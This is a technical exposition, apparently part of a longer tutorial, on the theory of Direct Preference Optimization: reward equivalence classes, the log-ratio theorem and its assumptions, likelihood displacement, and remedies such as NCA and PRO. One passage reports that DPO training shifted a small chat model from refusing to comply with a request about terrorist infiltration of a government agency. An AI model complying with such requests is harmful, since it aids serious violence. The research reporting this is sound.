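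The normalizer also fails to cancel when judges can reject both responses. Suppose they choose among A, B and "neither", where "neither" has a fixed reward of 0 and therefore a strength of 1. The true probability of choosing B is 7.389/(7.389 + 2.718 + 1) = 0.665. Replacing the rewards of A and B with their log ratios gives 1.957/(1.957 + 0.720 + 1) = 0.532, and the predicted share of "neither" triples from 0.090 to 0.272. Correcting this requires dividing the strength of "neither" by Z(x1) too, which means computing Z(x1).

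Response C also has a reward of 0, but choosing among A, B and C caused no difficulty because C is a response to the prompt, so its log ratio contains the same −V(x1) as the others. The reward of "neither" is fixed from outside. "Neither" also differs from a tie, which is a judgment about the distance between two responses, not about how good they are. A judge who answers "neither" is comparing the responses with a fixed standard. A judge who gives a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also using a fixed standard, but has no second response to subtract.

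## The claim that every reward has a log-ratio form

The DPO loss has log ratios where a reward model's loss would have rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log ratios can represent every preference that a reward model can, under conditions they describe in the main text only as "mild assumptions". This needs proof because a reward can be any set of numbers, while a log ratio must come from a policy, whose probabilities sum to one.

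### Equivalent rewards

Two rewards r and r′ are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)

For prompt x1, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (4, 5, 3) for A, B and C are equivalent because they differ by the same amount, f(x1) = 3, for every response. The function f can take a different value at each prompt. Every reward is equivalent to itself, any shift can be reversed, and two shifts in a row make one shift, so the relation sorts all rewards into classes that do not overlap. Doubling (1, 2, 0) gives (2, 4, 0), which belongs to another class because doubling is not a shift. Judges with the doubled rewards would prefer B to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881 instead of 0.731.

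**Lemma 1.** Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities.

The proof is the cancellation of V(x) from pairs and rankings, with f(x) in its place.

The lemma also covers incomplete rankings. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as the tests for a program, which often determine only part of the order of the responses. The paper adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all full rankings that agree with this partial order. A shift changes none of these probabilities, so their sum stays the same. If B ranks ahead of A and C, and the order of A and C is undetermined, the probability is 0.665 for every reward in the class.

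**Lemma 2.** Equivalent rewards give the same optimal policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove this from the formula for π*. The shift multiplies π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response, and therefore multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. For the rewards (4, 5, 3), Z(x1) is 75.84 instead of 3.776, and the optimal policy is still (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). The result also follows from the objective, because adding f(x) to the reward raises J(π) by f(x) for every policy π, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This argument doesn't need the formula for π*, so it also holds for a model that can represent only some distributions.

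*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains in general terms why the two lemmas belong together. Even unlimited data often leave a reward partly undetermined, but this does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Equivalent rewards produce the same comparison probabilities, and RLHF works without distinguishing them because they share an optimal policy.

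In DPO, the preference probabilities for all pairs of responses to a prompt determine every difference in reward between those responses, because σ is invertible. The optimal policy determines the same differences through its log ratios to the reference policy. The full set of probabilities therefore determines exactly the part of the reward that the optimal policy depends on, though real data sets cover only a few pairs.

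### Subtracting V(x)

**Theorem 1.** If π_ref gives every response a positive probability and β is positive, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π.

To prove it, take any reward r in the class and subtract V(x). Since V(x) depends only on the prompt, the result is equivalent to r. By the formula that expresses the reward through its optimal policy,

r(x,y) − V(x) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

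so the result has the required form, with π = π*.

**Proposition 1.** Each class contains only one such reward.

Suppose that a class contains the log ratios of two policies, π and π′. They differ by some f(x), so

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β)

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the two policies are the same.

The table applies the subtraction to three members of one class, with β = 1.

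| Rewards of A, B, C | Z(x1) | V(x1) | Rewards minus V(x1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 3.776 | 1.329 | (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329) |
| (4, 5, 3) | 75.84 | 4.329 | (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329) |
| (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329) | 1 | 0 | (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329) |

Rafailov and colleagues call subtracting V(x) a projection because doing it a second time changes nothing. A reward is a log ratio exactly when its Z(x) equals 1 at every prompt. For example, if we added 0.1 to each number in the last row, the corresponding "probabilities" would sum to 1.105 instead of 1.

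Dropping Z(x) from the DPO loss therefore picks one member of each class and excludes no class. This is only a convention, like the statisticians' fixed sum of strengths. With β = 1, it requires the strengths exp(r) to average 1 under π_ref. The judges' own reward doesn't have to satisfy this convention, and (1, 2, 0) does not. The theorem assumes that the judges have a reward, so it does not cover circular preferences.

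Every policy is optimal for the reward given by its own log ratio. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* shows that adding any function C(x) to that reward changes Z(x) to exp(C(x)/β) but leaves the policy optimal. The paper also warns that the reward changes along with the policy during training, so the policy's optimality for it does not show that training maximizes any fixed reward.

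### Rewards for single tokens

A reward can also score each token, with the score of a response being the sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the classes to this case. They count two token rewards as equivalent if the difference between them is

Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

where Φ is any function of the text so far that equals zero once the response has ended. Over a whole response these differences add up to −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt, so preferences between responses do not change. The log ratio of a token is its reward plus the value V after the token minus the value before it. That is a shift of the permitted kind, with Φ = V, and every class of token rewards therefore contains a log-ratio member.

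*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses wider classes, allowing any shift f(x, y_<t) that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Two rewards in such a class rank the possible next tokens after a given text the same way, but they can rank whole responses differently. For example, adding 5 to the reward of whatever token follows an opening "The" adds 5 to the total for every response that begins with "The" and continues, and leaves the others unchanged. Under the rule with Φ, later shifts must cancel any such gain before the response ends.

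The paper claims that each of its classes has exactly one log-ratio member, but its proof shows only that two such members would differ by a permitted shift, which is true of any two members of a class. The claim is still correct, because next-token probabilities sum to one after every text, so the shift must be zero by the argument for Proposition 1.

### The representative depends on β and π_ref

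The log-ratio member of a reward's class depends on β and the reference policy, although the class itself does not. With β = 0.5, V(x1) for the rewards (1, 2, 0) is 1.505, so the log-ratio member is (−0.505, 0.495, −1.505). Switching to a reference policy that favours B changes this member again.

| Objective | Representative of (1, 2, 0) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329) | (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) |
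| β = 0.5, π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.505, 0.495, −1.505) | (0.182, 0.808, 0.010) |
| β = 1, π_ref = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (−0.838, 0.162, −1.838) | (0.043, 0.941, 0.016) |
| β = 1, no reference policy | (−1.408, −0.408, −2.408) | (0.245, 0.665, 0.090) |

The last row follows *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which proves the same theorem for rewards of the form β log π(y|x). The objective in that case rewards the policy for being random instead of penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy. The normalizer is the unweighted sum of exp(r(x,y)/β) over y, and every representative is negative or zero because it is β times the logarithm of a probability.

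In every row B leads A by 1 and A leads C by 1, so all four representatives predict the same preferences, but the four policies differ a good deal. A formula with a different β, or with no reference, can also represent every class, so this ability is a weak reason to choose the log ratio. The reason to use this particular log ratio is that the developer wants the optimum of this particular penalized objective.

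### What a log ratio of zero means

It is tempting to read a positive log ratio as a sign of a good response and a negative one as a sign of a bad response. *From r to Q* contains an identity that shows the trouble with this. Average the log ratio over responses from the reference policy:

E_{y∼π_ref}[ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log( π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) ) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

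A KL divergence is never negative, so the average is never positive, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal. For x1 it is 0.5 × (−0.329) + 0.3 × 0.671 + 0.2 × (−1.329) = −0.229. This holds however good the reference policy's responses are. (The divergence here has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the training objective. Averaging over responses from π instead gives β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is 0.205 for the optimal policy and can never be negative.)

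For the optimal policy, a response has a log ratio of zero when its reward equals V(x), which depends on the other responses' rewards too. If the rewards for x1 were (9, 10, 8), all three responses might be excellent, but A would still have a log ratio of −0.329. If they were (−9, −8, −10), B might be dreadful but would still have a log ratio of 0.671. V(x) also depends on β. Suppose the model could write another response with a reward of 1.4, so rare that it hardly affects Z(x1). Its log ratio would be 0.071 at β = 1 and −0.105 at β = 0.5, although its quality would be the same.

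*From r to Q* uses the identity to explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled people who used the method. All log ratios are zero at the start of training, so their average over the reference policy's responses has to fall as soon as the policy changes. Developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses. If that model reproduces the distribution of those responses, their average log ratio must fall too.

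In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, the log ratios of preferred and rejected responses both fell after such fine-tuning, while the gap between them widened. Without the fine-tuning, the average log ratio showed little trend, and the log ratios of preferred responses stayed above zero. This fits the explanation, but the identity does not determine how large the fall should be. The identity also concerns an average, so a single preferred response can still become more likely, as B does.

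### The assumptions

**The claim assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.** Suppose that π_ref for x1 is (0.6, 0, 0.4) and the rewards are still (1, 2, 0), with β = 1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the penalty is infinite for a policy that gives positive probability to a response the reference policy never produces. The optimal policy therefore never produces B, although B has the highest reward. Z(x1) is 0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.031, and the optimal policy is (0.803, 0, 0.197).

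The log ratios of A and C are 0.291 and −0.709, which differ by 1, as they should. The log ratio of B is undefined because it is the logarithm of 0/0. If B's reward were −50 instead of 2, the optimal policy would be the same, but judges who usually preferred B to A would almost never do so. Lemma 2 still holds, because shifting the reward still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Theorem 1 fails, because no policy's log ratios can represent the judges' preferences about B.

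More data from the judges would not help, because if the policy gave B any positive probability, B's log ratio would be infinite, and so would the loss on every comparison that B lost. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a policy with the lowest DPO loss gives zero probability to any response in the data that has zero probability under the reference policy.

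Language models normally give every token some probability, so the assumption usually holds, but it can hold and still be of little use. If π_ref gave B a probability of one in a million, taken from the other two, B would have a well-defined log ratio of about 1.29, but the optimal policy would still produce B fewer than four times in a million.

**β is positive.** If β = 0, there is no penalty, and the best policy always answers B. The rewards (1, 2, 0) and (0, 100, 0) then lead to the same policy although they are not equivalent, and β log(π/π_ref) is zero for every response the policy can produce. If β is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the formula for π* gives the worst policy instead of the best.

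**Z(x) is finite.** *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* lists this condition, but Rafailov and colleagues do not. It holds whenever the rewards are finite and responses have a maximum length, because Z(x) is then a sum of finitely many finite terms.

The claim can fail when responses have no maximum length. Suppose a prompt has one possible response of each length n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the reference policy gives length n the probability 1/2^n, and the reward is n. At β = 1 each term of Z(x) is (e/2)^n = 1.359^n, so the sum is infinite. There is then no V(x) to subtract and no optimal policy, and no reward in this class has the log-ratio form. The preferences are still ordinary, since judges prefer each response to the one a token shorter with probability 0.731. At β = 2 the terms are 0.824^n, the sum is 4.69, and the theorem applies again.

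Z(x) is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above R shrinks more slowly than any exponential in R. For any R, Z(x) is at least exp(R/β) times that probability, and this product grows without limit as R increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for such rewards, some policies combine an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

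They add that a model with a limited context has finitely many possible texts, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though they can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. In their tests on two open reward models, the scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. For random tokens, one reward model's scores also looked roughly normal, and the other's were ambiguous. An infinite Z(x) is therefore mainly a gap in the theorem's statement, but rewards with very long tails would make V(x) depend on texts that almost nobody ever sees.

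Rafailov and colleagues assume that the policy can be any distribution when they derive π*, for what they call a "general non-parametric policy class". Theorem 1 relies on the same assumption, since the π whose log ratio represents an equivalence class of rewards may be any distribution. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then leave the model with a lower expected reward than before training.

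## What comparisons leave undetermined

Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one log-ratio reward, but identifying the class that contains the judges' reward requires knowing the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. A preference data set usually has only one pair of responses per prompt. The model's other possible responses are never compared, so the DPO loss has no term for them.

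### One pair and one unseen response

If judges of prompt x1 compare A with B many times and never see C, the DPO loss with β = 1 depends on the policy only through the difference ℓ(B) − ℓ(A). The loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 when this difference is 1. The optimal policy, (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), meets that condition, but so does (0.036, 0.059, 0.905), which divides the probabilities of A and B by ten and gives the rest to C. Every policy of the form (t, 1.631t, 1 − 2.631t) has the same loss. C is the worst of the three responses, and the policy that produces it about 90% of the time has J = −1.023, compared with 1.1 for the untrained reference policy.

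The comparisons determine the ratio of π(A) to π(B) but not their total. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one doesn't determine the total either, because C can have any remaining probability. The reward of C is therefore also unknown. If it were 5.14 instead of 0, the optimal policy would be (0.036, 0.059, 0.905). Each possible reward for C gives a different class of reward functions with its own log-ratio member, so the theorem still holds, but the data don't determine which class contains the judges' reward function.

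Comparing B with C often enough would determine the ratio between the probabilities of A and C, even if nobody compared A with C. In general, if we draw a line between any two responses that judges have compared, the data can fix probability ratios only within a connected group. An unseen response is a group by itself. With G groups, G − 1 numbers remain free after we require the probabilities to sum to one. The policy is unique only if the lines connect every response that can have positive probability. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the result for a single pair and notes that the solution is arbitrary for responses outside the data.

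Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) show this in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, first circulated in December 2023, by multiplying π(y_w|x) and π(y_l|x) by the same number M. Both log ratios shift by β log M, so the loss stays the same. They conclude that the KL penalty has failed, and they raise the same objection to IPO, whose squared loss limits how far the ratio of two probabilities can move but not how far each probability can move. In the example, the divergence from the reference is 0.205 for the first policy and 1.177 for the second, but each loss has the same value for both policies.

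Their remedy, maximum preference optimization (MPO), maximizes the probability that a policy restricted to the two responses would pick the preferred one, π(y_w|x)/(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)). M does not affect this fraction either. The scale comes from a second term, which trains the model on the data used to make the reference policy. If those data follow π_ref and the term has weight 1, the solution for x1 is (0.385, 0.415, 0.200). C keeps exactly its reference probability, which is reasonable when no judge has evaluated it.

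### Preferred responses that become less likely

With real models, both responses in a pair often lose probability during DPO training, a pattern called likelihood displacement. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and recorded average log probabilities.

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
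|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A fall of 61 in log probability makes a response about 10^26 times less likely. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more training than a developer would normally use, so the size of the fall is not typical. But Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, also found a fall on held-out data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a data set of prompts with several model-written responses each. The average log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, although some individual responses became more likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers for the tendency of both probabilities to fall towards zero.

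*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that any probability a pair of responses loses must go to other responses, and reports a measured shift of this kind. For long texts the amount is trivial, since a log probability of −247 is a probability of about 10^−107. The drop matters because the same update may also lower the probability of many similar texts, whose combined probability is large.

This does harm with refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an experiment by Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply.

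### Why the probabilities fall

The lost scale cannot by itself explain a fall. It gives many policies the same loss, but which of them training reaches depends on the model and the optimizer. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response to x1, and gradient descent starts from the reference policy. Each step on the A–B comparisons changes the logits of A and B by equal and opposite amounts and leaves C's unchanged. Training ends at (0.304, 0.496, 0.200), with B up from 0.3 and C almost unchanged.

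Now suppose the model has a single adjustable number w, and raising w by 1 lowers A's logit by 3 and B's by 2, perhaps because both responses contain a phrase that the update makes less likely. Training raises w to 1 and ends at (0.094, 0.153, 0.753). The loss is again 0.582, but B, the preferred response, has lost half its probability.

The shared parameter pushes B down, and nothing pushes it back up because the data contain no comparisons between B and C. The second policy's log ratios imply that judges would prefer B to C only 12 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 88 per cent. Training on such comparisons would have penalised that error heavily.

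For a real model, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair changes log π(y_w|x) by a positive multiple of

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

so the preferred response becomes less likely if the overlap g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². Yang and colleagues found a positive overlap for 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs. They attribute it to similarity between the two responses, and in one of their examples both are the single word "Female." But a positive overlap smaller than ‖g_w‖² only slows the rise, so the figure is suggestive and does not show that 71.4 per cent of preferred responses would fall.

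Training on one pair can also change the probabilities of responses in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. If updates spread this way, lowering the probability of a rejected response in one pair can also lower that of a preferred response in another, which the paper gives as a possible reason for displacement. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, suggest that the model forgets some of what it learned in fine-tuning. In their explanation, the fine-tuned model starts out giving both responses far more probability than nonsense, but later updates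 reduce that probability, and once the gap between the two responses is wide, the loss has almost no gradient left to restore it. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' log ratios rose at first and then declined steadily, which is consistent with this explanation.

*From r to Q* explains that fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses can also cause some of the fall. Gopalan and colleagues show that a restricted model can produce a bad policy even with unlimited comparisons covering every response.

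Yang and colleagues counter displacement by multiplying the rejected response's log ratio by a number f below 1, so that the loss depends on ℓ(y_w) − f ℓ(y_l). The weights 1 and −f do not sum to zero, so V(x) no longer cancels, and rewards and log ratios give results that differ by (1 − f)V(x). The same imbalance makes the loss sensitive to scale. With f = 0.95, dividing the probabilities of A and B by ten lowers ℓ(B) − f ℓ(A) from 0.984 to 0.868 and raises the loss. Yang and colleagues show that a smaller f helps the preferred response more but also narrows the gap between the two responses more, and they recommend values close to 1.

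### Noise contrastive alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive two losses from two classification tasks. Only one of the losses leaves undetermined what DPO does. Both use responses with numerical rewards, and the formulas below take β = 1.

In the first game, someone draws one response from the optimal policy π* and K − 1 responses from π_ref, shuffles them, and asks which came from π*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was response i is

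q_i = [ π*(yi|x)/π_ref(yi|x) ] / Σ_j [ π*(yj|x)/π_ref(yj|x) ] = exp(r(x,yi)) / Σ_j exp(r(x,yj))

Z(x) divides every ratio and cancels. The InfoNCA loss trains the policy's log ratios to give the same answer:

L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i q_i log( exp(ℓ(yi)) / Σ_j exp(ℓ(yj)) )

With two responses and the labels q sharpened to 1 and 0, this is the DPO loss. Chen, He and colleagues state that the best ℓ equals the reward plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. But if the K responses can be any that the reference policy can generate, that function must be −V(x), because no other choice makes the probabilities sum to one. The function becomes arbitrary when the data leave out some of those responses.

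The second game has only one response. A fair coin decides whether it comes from π* or π_ref, and the player guesses which. The probability that it came from π* is

π*(y|x) / ( π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x) ) = exp(r(x,y)) / ( exp(r(x,y)) + Z(x) ) = σ( r(x,y) − V(x) )

There is no second response to divide by, so V(x) stays in the answer. The policy's own version of this probability is σ(ℓ(y)), and matching the two gives ℓ(y) = r(x,y) − V(x) for each response separately. The exact loss weights log σ(ℓ(y)) by exp(r(x,y))/Z(x). Because Z(x) is unknown, Chen, He and colleagues replace it with the average of exp(r) over the K responses in the data, which gives the NCA loss:

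L_NCA = −Σ_i [ q_i log σ(ℓ(yi)) + (1/K) log σ(−ℓ(yi)) ]

The first term pushes every log ratio up and the second pushes it down, and they balance where exp(ℓ(yi)) = K q_i. For A and B, q is 0.269 and 0.731, so the policy for x1 is (0.269, 0.439, 0.292). This sets the scale, but to the wrong value. The average of exp(r) over A and B is 5.05, while Z(x1) is 3.78, because the average leaves out C and doesn't weight each response by its probability under the reference policy.

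The guarantee also depends on the coefficient in front of the log ratio. Chen, He and colleagues prove it for a coefficient of 1 but train with 0.01 or 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the exact Z(x1), matching all three targets for x1 would require probabilities that sum to 1.42, so no policy can match them all.

In the experiments, the probability of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Training on UltraInteract, a set of paired solutions to reasoning problems, lowered an 8×7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and raised it to 57.9 with NCA. A 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. The difference was small in general chat. After training on all four rated responses in UltraFeedback, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation,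 and DPO scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, NCA scored 90.3 and DPO scored 90.6.

Chen, He and colleagues suggest that falling probabilities do more harm on reasoning tasks because the preferred response is often the correct answer. That is plausible, but NCA also changes the shape of the loss and how strongly it pushes on each response, so these scores do not isolate the effect of restoring the scale.

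### Treating unseen responses as ties

Guo and colleagues take the DPO loss apart. If a share p of judges prefers y1 to y2 and Δ = ℓ(y1) − ℓ(y2), the average loss on the pair can be rewritten with the identity log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ:

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) = −(p − ½)Δ − ½[ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

For B against A at Δ = 1, the two parts are −0.231 and 0.813, which sum to 0.582. Guo and colleagues call the first part the optimizer. Averaged over all pairs, it pushes each response up or down separately, depending on how often that response beats a random alternative. They call the second part the regularizer. It is lowest when the two log ratios are equal, as they are under the reference policy, and it does not depend on the judges' verdict.

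They trace the lost scale to the regularizer, which ordinary DPO computes only for labelled pairs. This is not quite the whole cause, because the optimizer pushes A and B equally in opposite directions, so it too is unchanged when both log ratios shift by the same amount. Unlike the optimizer, the regularizer needs no preference labels, so one can extend it to responses that nobody has judged.

The full regularizer covers every pair of possible responses, so it treats an unseen response as tied with every other response. Guo and colleagues prove that, if an optimum exists, π/π_ref takes one common value for all unseen responses, a higher value for labelled responses that beat their alternatives, and a lower value for those that lose. These ratios average 1 under the reference policy. With one pair per prompt, the preferred response has the highest ratio, so the optimal policy must make it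 more likely than the reference policy does.

A sum over every pair of texts is too large to compute, so proximalized preference optimization (PRO) combines all unseen responses into one "hyper response" with probability 1 − π(y_w|x) − π(y_l|x). Guo and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal probabilities of the labelled responses unchanged, but the loss no longer controls how the remaining probability is divided among the unseen responses.

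For x1, C is the whole hyper response. With equal weight on the three pairs, the optimum is (0.374, 0.421, 0.205). The artificial ties make the log ratios imply that 65 per cent of judges prefer B to A, when the true figure is 73 per cent.

| Trained on A–B comparisons only | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, separate logits | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 1.197 |
| DPO, one shared parameter | 0.094 | 0.153 | 0.753 | −0.339 |
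| MPO | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.200 | 1.181 |
| NCA | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 1.035 |
| PRO | 0.374 | 0.421 | 0.205 | 1.177 |
| *Optimal policy* | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 1.329 |

The three remedies each give a definite answer, but none can discover that C is bad. (The rows for MPO, NCA and PRO assume a model that can represent any policy.)

With real texts, the hyper response has a probability so close to 1 that its log ratio is practically zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero in all their reported experiments. In those experiments, PRO is therefore DPO plus a term that pulls each labelled response's probability towards its reference value. If the data contain only one verdict for a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, while the PRO loss is lowest at log ratios of 0.756 and −0.756.

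Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on the Anthropic data with β = 0.1. During DPO training, responses grew much longer and, as judged by another language model, won less and less often against the preferred responses in the data. With PRO, length and win rate stayed near their early values. KTO, a method for ratings of single responses, does not rely on differences between two log ratios, yet the average length of its responses also grew, from 113.6 to 235.6. Longer responses are therefore not a reliable sign of a lost scale.

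A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on UltraFeedback with each method at its best β. PRO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions.

PRO can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Guo and colleagues split the Anthropic pairs into single labelled responses and threw away 99 per cent of the good ones, leaving about 100 bad responses for every good one. At the default regularizer weight of 2.5, PRO's win rate was 5.6 per cent, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. Weights of 10, 17.5 and 25 raised the win rate to 35.2, 57.2 and 52.0 per cent. KTO reached 22.6 per cent, and raising β did not fix the problem for either method. When they threw away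 99 per cent of the bad responses instead, PRO won 48.9 per cent at the default weight and KTO won 48.3 per cent.

The 57.2 per cent figure is higher than PRO's 53.4 on the full data, but it is the best of four settings, while the full-data run used the default weight. The result shows that a stronger pull towards the reference policy can prevent collapse when nearly all the feedback is negative, but not that unbalanced data are as good as balanced data.

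### Reward models have the same gap

RLHF trains its reward model on the same pairs as DPO, with the same kind of loss, so the reward model also has an undetermined constant. This is harmless when the constant is added to the reward of every response to a prompt, because it then does not affect the later training step.

Comparisons of A and B leave open a different constant, one added to the rewards of A and B but not C. The rewards (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5.14) fit the comparisons equally well, and RLHF turns the second set into (0.036, 0.059, 0.905), the same bad policy that DPO's loss allows. The reply therefore shows that RLHF shares the problem, but not that the problem is harmless. As Jiang and colleagues note, RLHF relies on the assumption that the reward model generalizes to responses outside its training data.

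Several papers argue that DPO is nonetheless at a disadvantage. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that any solution found by PPO also minimizes the DPO loss, while DPO has additional solutions that favour unseen responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the argument with a three-response example. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes the construction as one where DPO chooses a response that has zero probability under the RLHF policy. With finite rewards, the RLHF policy gives a response zero probability only if the reference policy does too.

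When the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, as language models normally do, the extra solutions disappear. Any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then the RLHF optimum for the reward given by its log ratio to the reference policy, and that reward fits the comparisons just as well. With an unrestricted reward model, DPO and RLHF then have the same set of solutions.

The two methods differ in how they select among the solutions that fit the comparisons. A trained reward model gives an unseen response C some score, good or bad. The policy step samples responses from the current policy and weighs their scores against divergence from the reference policy. If the scores for a prompt span a range of S, no response can become more than exp(S/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With S = 3 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 10^13, so a nonsense text that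 started at 10^−50 stays negligible. The DPO loss imposes no such limit on an unseen response.

*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO and IPO have no performance guarantee unless the comparisons cover everything the policy might write, while the divergence penalty in RLHF keeps the policy within what the reference policy could produce. In a small synthetic test, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that DPO raised the probability of some responses missing from the data, while PPO kept their probability low and found the best policy. The paper also stresses that PPO can exploit errors in the reward model, and it attributes both failures to narrow data.

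*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also points out that no term in the DPO loss raises the probability of an excellent response that is missing from the comparisons. A reward model might still score that response highly. Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets computed from absolute rewards would stop probability from drifting to unseen responses, but this approach requires a value for the normalizer.

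*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* advises against DPO when the data cover the possible answers poorly. Taken literally, this would rule out DPO for every data set of long texts, since none can cover more than a tiny fraction of what a model could write. Developers can still collect new comparisons of the responses that the trained policy produces. If the policy answered x1 with C nine times in ten, the judges would soon see C.

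## Ratings of single responses: why nothing cancels, and the first substitutes

A user who clicks thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer has usually seen only that answer. Richemond and colleagues point out that developers generally pay raters for comparisons, while users could supply single ratings in far larger numbers. Comparing also gets harder as models improve, because both responses are strong. These are good reasons to want a version of DPO that learns from single ratings. But with only one response, there is no second reward to subtract, so V(x) stays in the formula.

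### One rating, one equation

Suppose a rater gives response y a thumbs-up with probability σ(r(x,y)), so that a reward of zero means that half of all raters would approve. Replacing the reward with the log ratio plus V(x) gives

P(thumbs-up | x, y) = σ( ℓ(y) + V(x) ) = exp(V(x)) exp(ℓ(y)) / ( exp(V(x)) exp(ℓ(y)) + 1 )

The 1 represents the rater's fixed standard. Because the factor exp(V(x)) doesn't multiply this 1, the factor doesn't cancel, just as with the option "neither". Response A to prompt x1 has a true approval probability of σ(1) = 0.731, but its log ratio alone gives σ(−0.329) = 0.419. The two probabilities are 0.881 and 0.662 for B, and 0.500 and 0.209 for C.

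Ignoring V(x) also changes the policy that training finds. Suppose that raters judge an unlimited number of responses from the reference policy, and a developer fits σ(ℓ(y)) to their verdicts with cross-entropy loss. To match the approval rates, the log ratios would have to be 1, 2 and 0, but then the policy's probabilities would sum to Z(x1) = 3.776 instead of 1. The best fit among valid policies is (0.492, 0.394, 0.114). It leaves A more likely than B, although B is more likely under the optimal policy, (0.360, 0.587, 0.053).

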